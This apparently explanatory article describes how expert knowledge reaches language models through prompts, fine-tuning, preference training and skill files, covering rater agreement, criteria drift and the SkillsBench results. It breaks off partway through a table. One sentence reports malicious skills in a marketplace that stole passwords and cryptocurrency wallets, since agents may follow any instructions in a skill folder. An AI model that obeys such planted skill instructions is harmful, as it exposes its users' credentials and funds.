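# Using domain experts' knowledge to prompt and train pre-trained AI models

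## Ways of putting expert knowledge into a pre-trained model

A pre-trained language model is an AI system that has learned to predict text by training on a very large general collection, much of it web pages, before anyone adapts it to a particular field. Doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and other specialists can then shape what it produces by writing instructions for it, writing answers for it to copy, or judging its answers to guide further training. AI companies use all three methods, and a sizeable industry now supplies them with specialists.

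A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 175 billion weights. Pre-training sets their values by having the model predict the next word, over and over, across an enormous amount of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough rounds, the weights hold grammar, many facts, and the habits of all sorts of writers, including careless ones.

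Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the pre-training objective, predicting the next word on a web page, is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a question about a drug on a health forum may well draw a confident wrong reply, and a model that is good at predicting forum text will be good at predicting that reply too.

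The easiest way to change a model's output is to change the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including standing instructions, examples, documents and the user's question. The model uses its weights and the whole prompt to calculate how probable each possible next word is, adds one word, and repeats the calculation with that word included. A new sentence in the prompt changes those probabilities but not the weights, so a later conversation without that sentence starts from the same model as before.

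### One warning, three routes

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a model suggests the antibiotic clarithromycin to people with chest infections without asking what else they take. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, which can then build up and cause serious muscle damage, so patients should not take the two together. This fact very probably appeared many times in the model's pre-training data, but the model does not use it when a patient needs it.

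The pharmacist could write a rule into the prompt: before suggesting clarithromycin, ask about simvastatin, and if the patient takes it, suggest another antibiotic or a call to the prescriber about pausing the simvastatin. This requires her to put her knowledge into words, exceptions included, which is harder than it sounds for something she does by habit. In return she gets a record that anyone can read, correct or delete, and that takes effect at once. The rule does nothing in conversations where it is absent, though, and its presence is no guarantee that the model will follow it. (People who write many such rules can package them as a skill file, a set of procedures that an AI agent loads when it needs them.)

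The pharmacist could instead write the whole reply she wants the patient to read. A developer gathers many pairs of questions and target answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers by predicting the next word, much as in pre-training. This is called fine-tuning. It changes the weights, so the effect persists without a reminder in the prompt. This takes more work from the pharmacist, who has to write a complete and well-phrased answer for every case, and nothing in those answers marks the warning as the part that matters. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, name this as a weakness of training by copying, because the method doesn't distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from a trivial one, such as a choice between synonyms. Training would treat the wrong drug name as one wrong word, just as it would treat "queasiness" where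 the pharmacist wrote "nausea".

Finally, the model can write two replies, one with the warning and one without, and the pharmacist can pick the better one. Developers use her choice in reinforcement learning, which gives each output a number, the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a way of choosing outputs. Because no pharmacist could read every output generated during this training, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs she would prefer, and use it to assign the rewards.

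The pharmacist only has to choose the reply she prefers, and the record contains little beyond her choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. For each comparison, it stored two video clips and which one the person preferred, but not the reason. It split ties evenly between the clips and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. If the reply that warned about muscle damage was also longer and more polite, the pharmacist's choice could just as well reflect a preference for length or politeness. She can recover some of the lost reasoning by scoring replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but she then has to put her knowledge into words again.

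Developers can also train a model on pharmacy textbooks instead of relying on an expert. *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this continued pre-training treats every word in a document as equally important, and that fine-tuning on labelled question-and-answer pairs struggles to build the connected knowledge that complex reasoning needs. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning with calculated rewards, which beat the standard methods on medical, legal, astronomy and current-events data. This comparison comes from the method's own developers, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can add facts to a model as well as change how it responds.

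### Why judging is often easier than writing

The main reason to ask experts for a choice rather than a full written answer is that people can recognize good work that they could not produce, or could produce only slowly.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Picking the better of two attempts at a backflip is much easier than demonstrating one joint by joint. Contractors with no special expertise compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. The researchers also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

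Judging drug advice can take much longer than five seconds, because two pages of it take a while to read and checking a claim can take longer than writing one. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the project by Stiennon and colleagues, acknowledges that when an answer takes a person a lot of research to verify, collecting enough judgments to train on would take a long time.

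A 2020 project applied human comparisons to written text. The researchers collected Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters, and first trained models to copy those summaries. About 80 contractors then compared pairs of summaries, and the project published more than 64,000 comparisons. A reward model learned from the contractors' choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizing model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way outperformed one with 12 billion that had only been trained to copy the Reddit summaries. The contractors even preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones the Reddit users had written, so training on judgments had improved the model beyond the quality of the texts it first learned to copy.

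This experiment is weaker evidence about how to spend a pharmacist's hour than it first appears. The larger model copied summaries by Reddit users, who had no particular skill at summarizing. OpenAI also acknowledges that, because of the cost, its researchers never tried the obvious comparison, which was to spend a similar budget on high-quality written answers and train on those. The experiment shows that training on judgments can beat copying mediocre text, but not whether it beats copying an expert's writing.

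Developers seldom have to choose just one of these methods. InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) combined them in an order that many later projects followed. First, GPT-3 was fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by a team of 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, without human answers or rankings.

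It is practical to begin with some copying because reinforcement learning raises the odds of outputs that the policy already produces occasionally. If none of the model's replies mentions simvastatin, the pharmacist has no reply with the warning to prefer. Training on a modest number of written answers can get the model to give the warning sometimes, and comparisons can then make it more frequent.

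InstructGPT also provided an early comparison of training and prompting. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of plain GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%, so better prompting closed part of the gap, but training still had a clear advantage. Both comparisons used a GPT-3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Specialists today usually start with a model that has, so the advantage of further training may be smaller, or absent for some tasks.

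### From general contractors to paid specialists

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves. This was tolerable for the requests in their data. For example, one sample prompt asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, and most adults can judge whether the result is any good. But they lack the medical knowledge to judge whether an antibiotic is safe to take with simvastatin.

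Josh Dzieza's 2026 article for The Verge and New York Magazine, as translated in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that chatbots trained on general ratings became very good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much professional work. Software was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that check. No such check exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. To create one, Dzieza reports, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their field consists of. The search for expertise has gone well beyond the licensed professions. OpenAI was reportedly working with Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

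Intermediary firms recruit most of the experts. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, was an early one to draw attention. In early 2025, Nieman Lab found journalists working there to supplement their income or to replace their journalism work altogether. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers, has since become one of the largest. It pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous year's (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

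The advertised pay is high. Recruiters have offered attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing at $90 to $150 an hour for experienced financial advisers, who would audit how a model builds a portfolio, profiles a client's risk and plans retirement withdrawals. Annual earnings depend on how steady the work is.

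The work is often unsteady. Dzieza follows a writer he calls Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her over her webcam, and to take the job she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask and the ideal response to each. They then wrote "a detailed checklist of criteria that defined that ideal response", according to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which excerpts Dzieza's article. Each task therefore produced both an example response for a model to copy and criteria for scoring other responses. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project stopped two days after Katya began, and a few days later a supervisor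 announced that it had been cancelled.

OpenAI's summarization team had worked differently in 2020. It shared a chat room with its contractors, held one-to-one video calls with them, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they completed. The difference probably affects the quality of the work as well as the contractors' comfort, because someone who does not know who will read an answer has to guess what would make it good.

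Gretel Kahn's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (Reuters Institute, 2026) profiles four freelance journalists whose jobs show how loosely the term "AI trainer" is used. Bettina Blass spent a year and a half writing rules and prompts for a German start-up whose tool turns press releases and police notices into news articles. She had to spell out the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting the most important facts first. On a six-month contract at xAI, Khaleda Khan corrected the chatbot Grok's transcripts across different accents, flagged unnatural phrasing and traced how the model had arrived at invented facts about politics or crime. Darius Osborne labels AI-generated videos for Meta by whether they meet its quality standards, and feels he is not using his journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq annotated data in Urdu and English for Invisible Technologies,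 which paid her by the task, until competing for assignments exhausted her.

These four people's pay did not follow their expertise, though four cases are too few to generalize from. Osborne and Khan earned more than journalism would have paid them, while Blass, whose work drew most directly on what a journalist knows, earned less. Khan's contract was not renewed, and Dzieza expects that to be usual. In a passage excerpted by Longreads, he writes that any particular job will last only until the machines can mimic the skill.

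After the specialist leaves, there is still a record of their rules, example answers or verdicts, and a model that has used it. Whether the expert's knowledge improves the model's output, including on cases the expert never saw, is a separate question from whether it helps anyone understand why the model gave that output. Suppose the pharmacist's model has stopped suggesting clarithromycin to people who take simvastatin. The training may have tied the warning to that pair of drugs, or it may have made the model less likely to mention clarithromycin to anybody. A pharmacist who looked only at patients on simvastatin couldn't tell which had happened, because the answers would be the same.

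## Getting usable judgments from experts

To find out which had happened, the pharmacist would also need to see replies to patients who do not take simvastatin. Someone has to think of that in advance, and much of the work of collecting expert judgments is making decisions like this. In outline, a team chooses its experts and gathers cases, including hard ones and ones the model has already got wrong. It shows the experts real answers from the model and records their verdict on each answer, with a reason. It then groups the reasons into criteria, works through the disagreements, and sets aside some of the judged cases as held-out cases. These are not used to write prompts or train the model, so they can later provide a fair test.

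AI developers in the 1970s and 1980s relied on asking experts for their rules, as one might ask the pharmacist for hers instead of using cases. This was slow and missed a good deal of what the experts knew.

### Why experts can't just list their rules

Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning that she can use it but can't fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a prescription may look wrong to a pharmacist before she can say why.

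This caused trouble for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written if-then rules, for example to diagnose infections. Engineers got the rules by interviewing doctors and other specialists, and the interviews delayed the rest of the work, so researchers named the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes having two experts talk cases through with each other, argues that the format was partly to blame, because experts' judgment lost too much when engineers cut it into if-then statements, and the finished systems were brittle in open-ended situations. Language models can take in ordinary prose, so engineers no longer have to turn judgments into rules, but the pharmacist still has to know what to say.

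Researchers who study skilled work have developed better ways to find out what experts know, which they call cognitive task analysis. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training* lists several: observing experts at work, having them think aloud, prompting their memory with questions, and going back over critical incidents. A thorough analysis takes a lot of expert time. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months for it, typically with more than 15 experts.

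Even careful interviews can miss some of what experts know. In an earlier project, researchers interviewed four expert maths tutors and produced a three-step guide to answering a child's mistake. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared it with a guide that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote after reading 320 tutoring exchanges, each containing a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. When GPT-4o used each guide to answer new mistakes, its replies scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale with the guide from the exchanges than with the one from the interviews. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges had no such advantage, so the gain came from the experts' behaviour and not from the model's general knowledge of teaching.

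The guide drawn from the exchanges also helped people who had never tutored maths to write better replies, but most of the advantage was in how caring the replies sounded. Neither experiment found a statistically clear gain in usefulness. GPT-4o did the scoring in the main analysis, although the researchers got similar results with other models. The interviews seem to have captured fairly well what the tutors do, but missed some of how they say it.

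### Choosing the experts and the cases

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online, but realized these were too generic. To hear different ideas of what good advice is, they then recruited professors with classroom experience, researchers who study teaching, and consultants who advise lecturers. One expert, a self-described AI sceptic, thought a range of opinions about AI was good for the project.

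The experts met in three small 90-minute workshops. They edited the draft criteria, looked at chatbot answers alongside scores from a judge (a language model that grades outputs), and then tried the chatbot themselves. Several found it hard to remember that they were there to improve the criteria, not the chatbot. One wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and another wanted to change the wording and see how the scores changed, which the team's setup did not allow.

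Real cases are the best material, but they can be hard to get. One team wanted to record lecturers' consultations but gave up because recording would have damaged the lecturers' trust in the service. Instead, 18 experts typed replies to a simulated lecturer, producing more than 130 dialogues. One expert could write only two or three at a sitting because the simulated problems kept repeating.

Simulated cases can also leave out the hard part of a job. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated AI counsellors talking to AI clients. The clients were so compliant that the experts had little chance to see how a counsellor handled resistance, and their ratings of that skill were close to useless.

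For the pharmacist, a reasonable set would include a patient on simvastatin, one on pravastatin (a related drug that clarithromycin affects far less), one who mentions only "a cholesterol tablet", and one who takes nothing else. It should also include real failures, since seeing a bad answer often leads her to state a rule she would not otherwise have thought to mention. Simulation can help find more failures. In *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*, Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni (2025) had 12 people write instructions to keep a chatbot off a forbidden topic. When participants could watch the chatbot talk to simulated users, they explored about twice as widely and wrote instructions that worked better, but they felt no more successful. An expert's sense of having covered everything is therefore a poor guide to when to stop.

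The set need not be enormous. A project at the investment company Vanguard, for example, collected about 100 graded cases.

### Ratings, choices, critiques and edits

Experts can give a verdict in several forms. If the pharmacist rates each reply from 1 to 5, the developer learns whether a reply is good enough to send and can compare replies to different patients. But people use scales differently, so one pharmacist's 3 may be another's 4. Adding scales brings in less information than it seems to. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists' ratings of how severe a harm would be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, so the two scales recorded almost the same thing.

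Asking experts to choose the better of two replies avoids the problem of differing scales and is usually quicker, but both replies may be dangerous. If both tell a patient on simvastatin to take clarithromycin, a pharmacist may choose the more polite one, and it will be recorded as the better reply even though she would never have let a patient read it.

A written critique can show why an expert objected, and it can expose verdicts that don't deserve much trust. *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of people assessing chatbot answers, found that some evaluators gave good scores alongside negative comments and others gave no explanation. It concludes that in one case, evaluators valued length and apparent effort above accuracy. Comments from good critics can also show how criteria fit together. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) collected ratings, pairwise choices and comments from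 creative professionals. The comments suggested an order that average scores would not show: an output first had to be usable, fidelity to the prompt then separated the usable ones, and visual appeal settled close contests.

Critiques take time, however. The experts Szymanski and colleagues observed had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification. They found this so tedious that the developers took over the grading.

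The pharmacist could also edit the reply. If she inserts a question about cholesterol drugs and leaves the rest alone, the edit shows what was missing. The developer gets a target answer and also a comparison, since she presumably prefers her version to the original. Editing is slower than choosing, though, and she may patch the model's draft when she would have written something quite different herself. The edit also doesn't record her reason for making it. A sensible compromise is to ask for a verdict and one sentence of explanation on every case, and to save edits for the failures that matter most.

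### Criteria that change during the grading

All of this assumes that the pharmacist knows her standards before she starts. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) watched nine people who build products with language models grade outputs and write criteria for them. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet. Two participants at first rejected any list containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept lists of mostly proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. One gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

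People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participants were nine software practitioners working mostly on a task that the researchers supplied, but the same thing could easily happen to a pharmacist. She might have no rule about replies that warn of the interaction and then tell the patient to stop simvastatin for good, because it had never occurred to her that a model would say that.

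Later work found that experts' scores also vary when the material stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers were not told to expect that one idea would appear in both rounds. Individual scores for that idea moved so much between rounds that a change of less than about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale could be noise. The researchers weighted originality, feasibility and other qualities much the same in both rounds.

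Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to select ideas that matched the first set of ratings. The system appeared to improve, but the improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score. That change averaged only 0.44 points and could be chance, so the study is stronger evidence that single ratings are unreliable than that the researchers' standards shifted in a particular direction. In either case, a developer who tunes a model to scores from one afternoon may be fitting it to judgments the experts would not repeat on another day.

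A list of criteria can keep growing even when a model writes it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model compared pairs of answers during training and added criteria as new faults appeared. In *iRULER* (2026), Bai, Muller and colleagues built a rubric-writing tool on the assumption that criteria will change, and included a second rubric for checking the quality of each draft.

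One of Shankar's participants thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That seems right, and the experts should then regrade those examples. They should judge the held-out cases last, or rejudge them once the criteria settle. Otherwise the final test will measure the model against criteria the experts have since dropped.

### Measuring agreement

When two experts grade the same answers, the simplest measure of agreement is how often they give the same verdict. But if both accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

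Suppose two pharmacists each judge the same 100 answers.

| | Second pharmacist accepts | Second pharmacist rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First pharmacist accepts** | 60 | 10 |
| **First pharmacist rejects** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 70 answers and rejects 30. If they kept those rates but gave out their verdicts at random, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

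kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa when chance agreement is higher. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models sorted grading criteria into types and also agreed 80% of the time. Most of the criteria were of one type, so chance agreement was 65% and kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.43.

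Kappa does not show whether one expert is stricter than the other. If the first pharmacist had accepted all 20 of the disputed answers and the second had rejected them all, kappa would be about 0.55, almost the same as before. But the second pharmacist would then be the stricter one, and a conversation about where to draw the line might resolve the disagreement. The table would show this pattern, so it is worth checking along with kappa.

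*PsychoSafe* (2026) points out that plain kappa also handles five-point scales badly, because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as bad as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. Many studies instead use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and noise. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Another alternative, Krippendorff's alpha, works with any number of raters and with missing scores.

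All of these measures can mislead when the answers barely differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how models behaved over many days of conversation. The raters agreed most about four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout, yet alpha for those models was negative. Their scores varied so little that a few stray ones were enough to push it below zero.

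### When qualified experts disagree

Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising, the psychiatrists worked alone and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. Agreement was poor on all eight, with an intraclass correlation ranging from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI's role. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations and least about replies on ADHD, though the difference was only about 0.14 of a point.

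Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were looking for different things. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The strictest emphasized cultural context, and gave a good mark for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries.

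Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as experts systematically scoring in opposite directions. But alpha could be about as low if one rater were consistently stricter than another. The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't distinguish the effect of a school of thought from one person's scoring habits.

Borgohain and Mariathas found a different pattern in a much larger group, 186 physicians who judged whether a model's replies met written criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their 60,896 verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to particular combinations of case, criterion and physician. One likely reason for the contrast is that a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion leaves less room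 for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference, with disagreement at 13.4%. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Disagreements can come from mistakes, unclear questions or real differences of professional opinion, and averaging the scores is a good response only to mistakes. If a pharmacist misreads a dose, her colleagues' scores will dilute the error. In the counselling study, a single expert's scores had an ICC of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, while the ICC for averaged scores was estimated at 0.79 to 0.84. These estimates are rough because different experts rated different transcripts. Taking the middle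 score also limits the effect of a rater who is always a little generous, as it did in the delusions study.

When experts disagree because the question was unclear, averaging their scores is unhelpful because it hides a problem the team could fix. Suppose one pharmacist assumes that "a cholesterol tablet" means simvastatin and rejects a reply, while another assumes pravastatin and accepts it. The team should either add the drug's name or leave it out deliberately and ask the experts whether the model should have checked which drug was meant.

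When experts really do hold different views, their average rating may reflect a view that none of them holds. One psychiatrist often gave a 4 for boundaries where the strictest gave a 2, and a model trained on the average of 3 would learn neither standard. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible position. They recommend asking experts to state their approach in advance, keeping their ratings separate, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a person should review the case.

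That may be too pessimistic about boundaries. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply contains a reminder that it comes from an AI. The chatbot's operator can decide openly whether it should contain one, and write down the decision along with who disagreed and why.

A team can tell these causes apart by showing an expert the same case again some weeks later, adding the missing facts to see whether the disagreement disappears, and asking the experts who still disagree for their reasons. Repeating cases takes little effort but is rarely done. Neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians judged any reply twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

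### What a small panel misses

High agreement doesn't show that a panel is right. Three hospital pharmacists might agree on every case but never think of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that interacts with many medicines, because their patients rarely mention it. Their criteria then wouldn't cover it, and if they also judge the held-out cases, the model will pass that test despite having the same gap.

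Later steps can multiply an omission like this. The teaching chatbot's developers had too few expert dialogues to train on, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style, which they did not have time to check directly. Any teaching problem the original experts overlooked was likely to be missing from the synthetic dialogues too. The developers then did much of the grading themselves, reasoning that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria.

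Adding more people of the same kind only partly helps. Jafari and colleagues note that their psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and that patients, carers and peer support workers might judge the replies differently. For the pharmacist's model, a community pharmacist from outside the panel could write and judge some of the held-out cases. The team could also add real patients' questions that no expert had chosen.

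## Writing expert knowledge into prompts and skill files

Once the pharmacist has judged a few dozen replies and explained her verdicts, the team has notes on what the model gets wrong. The quickest way to use these notes is to put them in the prompt. They will probably contain several kinds of knowledge.

| What she can write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can build up and damage muscle. |
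| Decision rules | If the patient takes simvastatin, do not suggest taking clarithromycin with it. |
| Procedures | Ask about allergies, then current medicines, then herbal remedies, before discussing antibiotics. |
| Worked cases | A patient mentions "a cholesterol tablet". Here is the reply I would send, and why. |
| Prohibitions | Never tell a patient to stop a cholesterol drug for good. |
| Signs that a case needs referral | Muscle pain or dark urine after taking both drugs needs urgent medical help. |

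Rules, the facts behind them and worked cases work best together. A rule about simvastatin doesn't cover the next drug with the same problem, but a model that also has the fact behind the rule might spot it. A worked case can convey a tone or a judgment that a pharmacist can't put into a rule, though the model may also copy details that don't matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Ask the AI* that the order of the examples in a prompt also affects the model's output.

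She also has to decide where to put this knowledge. The model reads standing instructions in every conversation, so they suit short rules that always apply, perhaps with a few worked cases. A table of thousands of drug interactions is too long to include there, but a program can search it for the rows relevant to a patient's question and add only those to the prompt. This is called retrieval, and the answer depends on the search finding the right rows. Skill files suit procedures that the model needs only sometimes.

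Software developers already write standing instructions for AI agents that work on their code. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes one such file from a bioinformatics project, with 21 lines on how to run commands, what code style to follow and where things are. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these files well and did more testing and exploring as a result, but did not succeed significantly more often. So an expert who sees a model following her instructions still has to check whether they improve its answers.

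### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose the pharmacist's first draft is this:

> Be careful about drug interactions when recommending antibiotics.

This gives the model no fact it lacks and no way to tell whether it has been careful enough. She could write this instead:

> Before suggesting clarithromycin, ask for the name of every medicine the patient takes, including any for cholesterol. If they take simvastatin, do not suggest taking the two together. Tell them to ask the prescriber about a different antibiotic or about pausing the simvastatin during the course. If they know only that they take "a cholesterol tablet", ask them to read the name on the box. Look up any other cholesterol drug in the statin table. Never tell a patient to stop a cholesterol drug for good. If they have already taken both drugs and have muscle pain, weakness or dark urine, tell them to get urgent medical help.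 If they take nothing for cholesterol, do not raise the subject again.

The new version is longer because it contains decisions the first draft left to the model. The last sentence is there to stop the model from warning everybody.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for AI agents, formally defines a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R), which work as a checklist. C is a test of whether the skill applies, π is the procedure to follow, T is a test of whether the job is finished, and R is the name and format that other software uses to call the skill. The first draft has a rough C and almost no π. The rewrite has both, along with instructions for when the model should hand over to a person.

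Being specific doesn't require more technical words. For a master's thesis, *Prompt Engineering*, Schreiter (2024) replaced words in science, medical and legal questions with more or less specific synonyms and tested four models on the reworded questions. More specific vocabulary generally made no significant difference, and very specific verbs made answers to reasoning questions worse. The models are old now, but the pharmacist probably gains little by changing "muscle damage" to "rhabdomyolysis".

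### How an agent loads a skill file

The AI company Anthropic introduced skill files for its Claude models in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which must give a name, a description and some instructions. The rest is optional. The pharmacist's folder might look like this:

```
antibiotic-check/
    SKILL.md               name, description, main instructions
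    references/
        statins.md         what to do for each cholesterol drug
    scripts/
        check_pair.py      looks up two drugs in a table
```

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how an agent reads such a folder a piece at a time. For the pharmacist's skill, it would go like this:

1. When the agent starts, its software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. This takes about 100 tokens (short chunks of text) per skill, according to Anthropic's documentation.
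2. A patient asks what to take for a chest infection. The description of the pharmacist's skill fits the request, so the agent opens SKILL.md, and the full instructions become part of the prompt.
3. The patient takes atorvastatin, another cholesterol drug. The instructions point to statins.md for this, so the agent opens that file too. If the patient took nothing for cholesterol, the file would stay closed.
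4. The agent can run the script to check a pair of drugs. Only the result has to enter the prompt, not the code or the whole table.
5. The agent writes its reply with all of this text in front of it.

An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills without filling its prompt with them. The weak point is the second step. Gemini CLI's *Agent Skill best practices*, Google's advice for its own agent, points out that the model has to decide whether to open a skill from its description alone. "Helps with medicines" is a poor description. "Use when a patient describes an infection or asks about an antibiotic, even if they mention no other medicines" is much better, because the patient most at risk is the one who doesn't think to mention simvastatin. The agent may still fail to open the file, so a rule that it must never miss belongs in the standing instructions.

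The number of skills has grown quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million by spring 2026, although they may have counted some more than once. The average quality score was only 6.2 out of 12. Some skills are also dangerous, since an agent may follow any instructions and run any code in the skill's folder. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and reading the files of any others first.

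### What curated skills add

*SkillsBench* is also the largest test so far of whether good skills help. Contributors submitted 400 tasks based on real professional work, and reviewers kept 87, in eight domains. Each task has written instructions, a folder of skills, a reference solution and automatic tests, and an agent passes a task only if its work passes every test. A specialist would need one to four hours for most of the tasks and longer for 28. Each skill had to explain a method for a whole class of problems. To keep answers out of the skills, reviewers rejected any that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs.

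Li, Liu and colleagues used 18 set-ups, each of which paired a language model with a harness, the software that lets it use files and tools. Every set-up attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 set-ups improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. To compare set-ups that started from different levels, the researchers also calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

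normalized gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

On average, the skills removed 25.5% of the failures. They also made up for some differences between models. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, passed 34.9% of the time with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them (32.7%).

The gains varied a lot between domains.

| Domain | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
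|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
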